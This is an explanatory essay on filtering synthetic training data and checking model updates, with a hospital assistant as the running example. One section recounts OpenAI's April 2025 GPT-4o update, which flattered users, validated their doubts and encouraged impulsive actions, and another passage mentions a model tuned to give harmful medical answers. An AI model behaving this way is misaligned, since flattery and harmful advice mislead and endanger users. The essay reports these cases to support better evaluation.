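A separate checking model can pass on its own errors. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simple statistical model that generates data, discards whatever a checker rejects and retrains on the rest. Over many rounds, the model converges to the centre of the range the checker accepts. For example, if the true value is 20 and the model's estimate moves from 12 to the checker's centre of 25, its error falls from 8 to 0 and then rises to 5. A stricter checker changes the speed of convergence but not the final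 value. The hospital has some protection because its staff keep supplying answers from outside the loop, but it would have less if it trained mostly on generated answers.

### Why the filter gets no evidence about its rejections

A bank learns whether a customer repays a loan only if it makes the loan. Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem*, point out that the bank learns from mistaken approvals because it sees the defaults, but can go on making mistaken rejections indefinitely. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. Medicine has a related problem called verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work from 1983. If doctors give a definitive test only to selected patients, estimates of how well a quicker test works can be wrong.

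*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows how bad the result can be even when the data never changes. In its example, 90% of applicants have the feature $x = -1$, 10% have $x = 1$, and all of them would repay. The bank scores each applicant $\theta x$, where $\theta$ lies between 0 and a maximum $B$, and lends if the score is at least 0.

If the bank could see every outcome, the best value of $\theta$ would be 0, and it would lend to everyone. But with any positive $\theta$ it lends only to the 10%, who all repay, so retraining on their records pushes $\theta$ up to $B$. The bank keeps rejecting 90% of its applicants, and its records contain no sign of a mistake.

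Pacchiano and colleagues break the loop by temporarily retraining the model on each new applicant as if that person had repaid. If the retrained model predicts repayment, the bank makes the loan. Among applicants the current model would reject, their method was three to five times as likely to accept one who would repay as one who would not.

The hospital has an easier problem than the bank because a rejected pair already includes its answer, so a pharmacist can check the pair without first training a model on it. The filter doesn't do this check itself, and the hospital can do it only if it keeps some of the rejected pairs.

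Measurements that rely on the filter have the same weakness. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model solve school mathematics problems while GPT-4o-mini checked its solutions. Whenever the checker rejected a solution, they trained the model on a correction. The error rate estimated using the checker stayed at about 3% every round, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. Training had made the model worse, and the estimate did not show it. They ran the loop with only one random seed, but the gap is too large to explain by chance.

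According to their theory, the errors that remain when such a loop works are mainly the ones the checker accepts. If a model gets 20% of questions wrong and the checker accepts 40% of those wrong answers, 8% of all answers are errors that never lead to a correction. More rounds mainly remove the other 12%, which the checker rejects.

A filter also scores only the pairs that arrive. If the hospital's April batch has no questions about doses for patients with kidney disease, nobody can tell from the scores that the model has forgotten how to answer them. An updated proxy may have forgotten too, but that helps only once such questions arrive again.

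### Three things a filter can be aligned with

An updated filter fits the model's present state, so it can recognise what the model already predicts well. An influence filter with a target set fits performance on that target. The operator also has values, such as preventing serious harm to patients, that neither score may reflect. Here is how three pairs in the April batch might compare:

| Pair | IFD with the current model | Expected gain on the monthly test | Value to the hospital |
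|---|---|---|---|
| A speech for a colleague's retirement | 0.93 | None | Low |
| An exam question about a common antibiotic | 0.70 | High | Moderate |
| A warning about a rare, fatal drug combination | 0.62 | None | High |

A filter that can keep only one pair will keep the speech if it ranks by IFD, or the exam question if it ranks by influence on the test, but the hospital would keep the warning. Refreshing the scores more often won't fix this, because all the scores in the table may already be up to date.

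A test built from common questions doesn't measure whether a model helps prevent rare deaths. The hospital could add rare drug combinations to the target set, which would bring the influence score closer to the hospital's values, but somebody has to think of those combinations first.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar conflict between what it measured and what it wanted. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then powering ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

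OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several checks that the update had gone through. The automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version in a controlled comparison seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. The release process had no specific test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI decided to trust the measurements over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

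The training had used a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such a reward is similar to a filter's score because it determines which responses training favours. OpenAI believes that the new reward, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial alone, weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment separating the causes. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's shorter account, adds that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The users in the comparison probably liked being agreed with, so adding more users of the same kind would not have revealed the problem.

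By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and let behaviour problems block a release, even when the evidence comes from testers' impressions.

Like the testers, a nurse who says that the new assistant "sounds too sure" may have noticed something that the monthly test doesn't measure. The hospital should investigate before it replaces the model. It should also expect warnings to come more slowly than OpenAI's did, since a few hundred staff may take weeks to find a fault that ChatGPT's users found in a weekend.

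### How a worse model can pass a small or old test

Lin and colleagues deploy a candidate only if it beats the current model on a test, but with a small test, chance can decide the winner. Suppose the hospital's test has 400 questions, and an update changes the result on 20% of them, with some answers improving and others getting worse. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.20}{400}} \approx 0.022$$

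or 2.2 percentage points. A candidate that is really 1 point worse will still win about one time in three.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) recommends stating the smallest change a test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. For the hospital, this is 6.3 points. Halving that figure takes four times as many questions, or 1,600. Kaplan also tests the same model twice as a control, since any difference between the two runs must be noise.

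An overall score can stay the same even when one skill changes. In a preliminary run by Kaplan, the overall score on seven kinds of behaviour didn't change, although two of them had clearly shifted.

The test must also use the same settings as the deployed assistant. Kaplan tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical answers, three quarters of which were subtly harmful. The tuned model gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions when it reasoned before answering, and to 42% with reasoning switched off. If the hospital tests with reasoning on and later switches it off to save time, the test result will no longer apply.

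Some failures don't show up in average correctness. In a small manual study, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that newer versions of Claude sometimes broke format rules that older versions had followed, for example by returning JavaScript when the prompt asked for Python. A hospital whose software reads the assistant's answers should test their format separately from their correctness.

In their survey of self-improving models, Yang and colleagues argue that fixed benchmarks soon become outdated too, and that evaluation must continue as the model changes. If a drug's recommended dose changes, an old test can mark the right answer as wrong and keep a better model from being deployed. But replacing all the questions every month would hide slow declines. *RADE* (2026) therefore recommends testing every update on two sets, one kept from update to update and one drawn from recent, changed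 data.

*RADE* also proposes counting how often two versions of a model give different types of response to the same question, such as answering, declining or referring the user to a person. If the hospital's new model gives a different type of response from the old one on 18 of 300 fixed questions, the rate is 6%, and staff can read all 18. Some of the changes may be improvements. The count misses cases where the new model gives a wrong dose and the old one gave the right dose, because both responses are answers, so the hospital still has to grade the content.

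### When the judge changes

If the hospital uses another language model to grade free-text answers, an update from that model's supplier could make the grading stricter or more lenient. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of old and new versions of judge models on essays from Brazil's national exam, which examiners score out of 1,000. Average scores changed by between −133 and +125 points from the old version to the new.

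A new judge can also fail to distinguish good answers from bad ones. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, one new version of Mistral Small gave 93% of research proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each. Switching to it replaced 59% of the proposals in the top 30%. The study recommends about 200 trial gradings before using a new judge. If most scores are identical, the operator should not use the judge. The trial also shows whether the new judge ranks items differently or only scores them higher or lower overall. The same precaution applies to any filter that uses a model's quality grades.

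If scores fall, the hospital needs to know whether the assistant or the judge has changed. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) has the current judge regularly regrade a fixed set of answers that people have already graded. Changes in the assistant can't affect these stored answers, so if their grades move, the judge has changed. The method detected a real version change in all 60 test runs.

Li also found that a common procedure, repeating a test at the 5% level with every new observation, gave false alarms in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed. Even twelve independent monthly tests at the 5% level would give at least one false alarm in 46% of years. The hospital can use a stricter level for each test or, as Li does, a method designed for continuous monitoring.

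A judge that never changes can also become unsuitable. *PromptOps* (2026) describes how a fixed judge's agreement with human graders can fall because new kinds of cases arrive. The hospital should therefore have people grade some recent answers too, and keep these apart from the fixed set.

### How small losses add up

Many operators accept an update that is slightly worse on one measure if it is better on another. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated a long series of such updates to a diagnostic program. Their approval rule allowed an update to lose up to 5 points of either sensitivity (the share of sick patients the program identifies) or specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears) if the other improved.

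Each new version lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the measure that fell alternated with each update. Every update was acceptable compared with the version before it, but every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points, so twenty would lower them by 12.5. Drug researchers call this bio-creep, and it can happen when they compare each new drug only with the last one approved.

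Comparing every candidate with the original version would limit the total loss, but the program could still lose any improvements made since then. Feng and colleagues controlled the problem by requiring each update to be acceptable compared with all previously approved versions. They also made each test stricter to account for the number of tests.

Their guarantee assumes that the patients and the data source stay the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that this is unlikely over long periods. In practice, a hospital can record the best score so far on each old skill and block any candidate that falls more than a set margin below it. The best of many noisy scores is partly luck, so the hospital should retest the checkpoint that achieved it before using its score as the standard.

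### Checks for every round

The hospital can track how well the proxy agrees with the deployed model by having both score the same 300 held-out pairs after each update. The software calculates the rank correlation between their scores, much as CDIS does for old and new scores, and counts how many pairs appear in both models' top 100. If that count falls from 75 in January to 55 in April, their rankings are diverging. Agreement doesn't prove that the filter is right, though, since both models may have learned the same wrong dose.

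Recording the distribution of scores each month helps the hospital tell a change in the data from a change in the scoring model. It only needs to record the average, the spread, the share above 1 and the share that passes the threshold. Suppose the average for the new batch falls from 0.70 to 0.55. If the average for the fixed sample is still 0.70, the incoming data has changed. If it has also fallen to 0.55, the scoring model has probably changed, and the hospital should check whether the threshold still makes sense.

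To find out whether the scores help, the hospital needs a random control, such as a second adapter trained on the same number of randomly chosen pairs. One comparison of the two models on 400 questions is too noisy to settle the matter, but the average of twelve monthly comparisons on new questions has a standard error of only about 0.6 points. Anand and colleagues tested five scores on sentence pairs and found that most didn't beat random selection until tuned. Their best score helped when they added wrong labels to the data, but it identified the mislabelled examples no better than chance. A filter can therefore beat random selection without removing errors, so the hospital has to check for errors separately.

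The control shows whether the filter works on average, but doesn't correct the deployed model. To correct it, the hospital could train the model on a random 2% of rejected pairs after a pharmacist has checked them. This would give the filter a way out of the loop described in the bank example.

A fixed test of old skills has to include every department, even those that sent no questions this month. With 100 questions per department, a single month's results will show only large losses, so staff should also look at the trend across months. They should never add the test questions to the training data. When a guideline changes, they should correct the test's answer and re-grade earlier models' stored responses.

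*PRISM* (2026) describes a production system on the commercial platform Yellow.ai that re-runs an assistant's full set of tests every day. When a previously passing test fails, the software drafts a fix to the prompt and an operator reviews it. A hospital that runs its own model has less reason to expect changes between updates, but daily tests would still catch an incorrect setting or a damaged document collection.

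If an update goes wrong, the hospital has to restore the model, the proxy and the threshold together. Suppose the April proxy's scores were 0.15 lower than the March proxy's, so the hospital lowered the threshold from 0.60 to 0.45. If it then restores the March model and proxy but leaves the threshold at 0.45, more than 99% of pairs will pass instead of about 84% (if scores average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.10). The filter will appear to run normally but remove almost nothing. The hospital must also restore any running averages and stored scores, and it should rescore April's pairs with the restored proxy.

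### Auditing the rejected pairs

Suppose the filter has rejected 20,000 of 30,000 pairs. The hospital randomly samples 500 of the rejected pairs. The deployed model answers the question in each pair, and a pharmacist checks the model's answer and the collected answer without knowing which is which. The hospital counts a pair as useful if the collected answer is right and the model's is wrong.

If 40 of the 500 are useful, the estimated rate of wrong rejections is 8%. Its standard error is

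$$\sqrt{\frac{0.08 \times 0.92}{500}} \approx 0.012$$

or 1.2 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 5.6% to 10.4%, so the filter probably rejected between 1,100 and 2,100 useful pairs, with 1,600 as the best estimate.

Whether losing 1,600 useful pairs is acceptable depends on how many the filter kept. If half the pairs in a similar sample of the kept data are useful, the filter kept about 5,000 useful pairs. It therefore kept 76% of the useful pairs in a third of the data, compared with 33% for a random third.

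The average can hide a serious failure in one department. Suppose 50 of the 500 sampled pairs are about insurance, and 25 of these are useful. The rate is 50% for insurance and 3.3% for everything else (15 of 450). The hospital should lower the threshold for insurance or give it a quota, and leave the rest of the filter unchanged. It should draw an extra sample for rare but dangerous subjects, because even if none of 50 pairs is useful, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 6%.

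Lawyers use similar audits when software helps them search large collections of documents. They call the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant "elusion". According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), a sample of 2,399 documents estimates elusion to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence, whatever the true share. The hospital's smaller sample is almost as precise because its rate is well below 50%.

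Some legal reviewers draw a sample, continue the review if the result is bad, and repeat until a sample looks good. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) warns that this makes the final estimate too optimistic, because reviewers are more likely to stop on a lucky sample. To avoid the same mistake when it changes its threshold after an audit, the hospital should decide the size of the next sample in advance and report the result even if it is worse.
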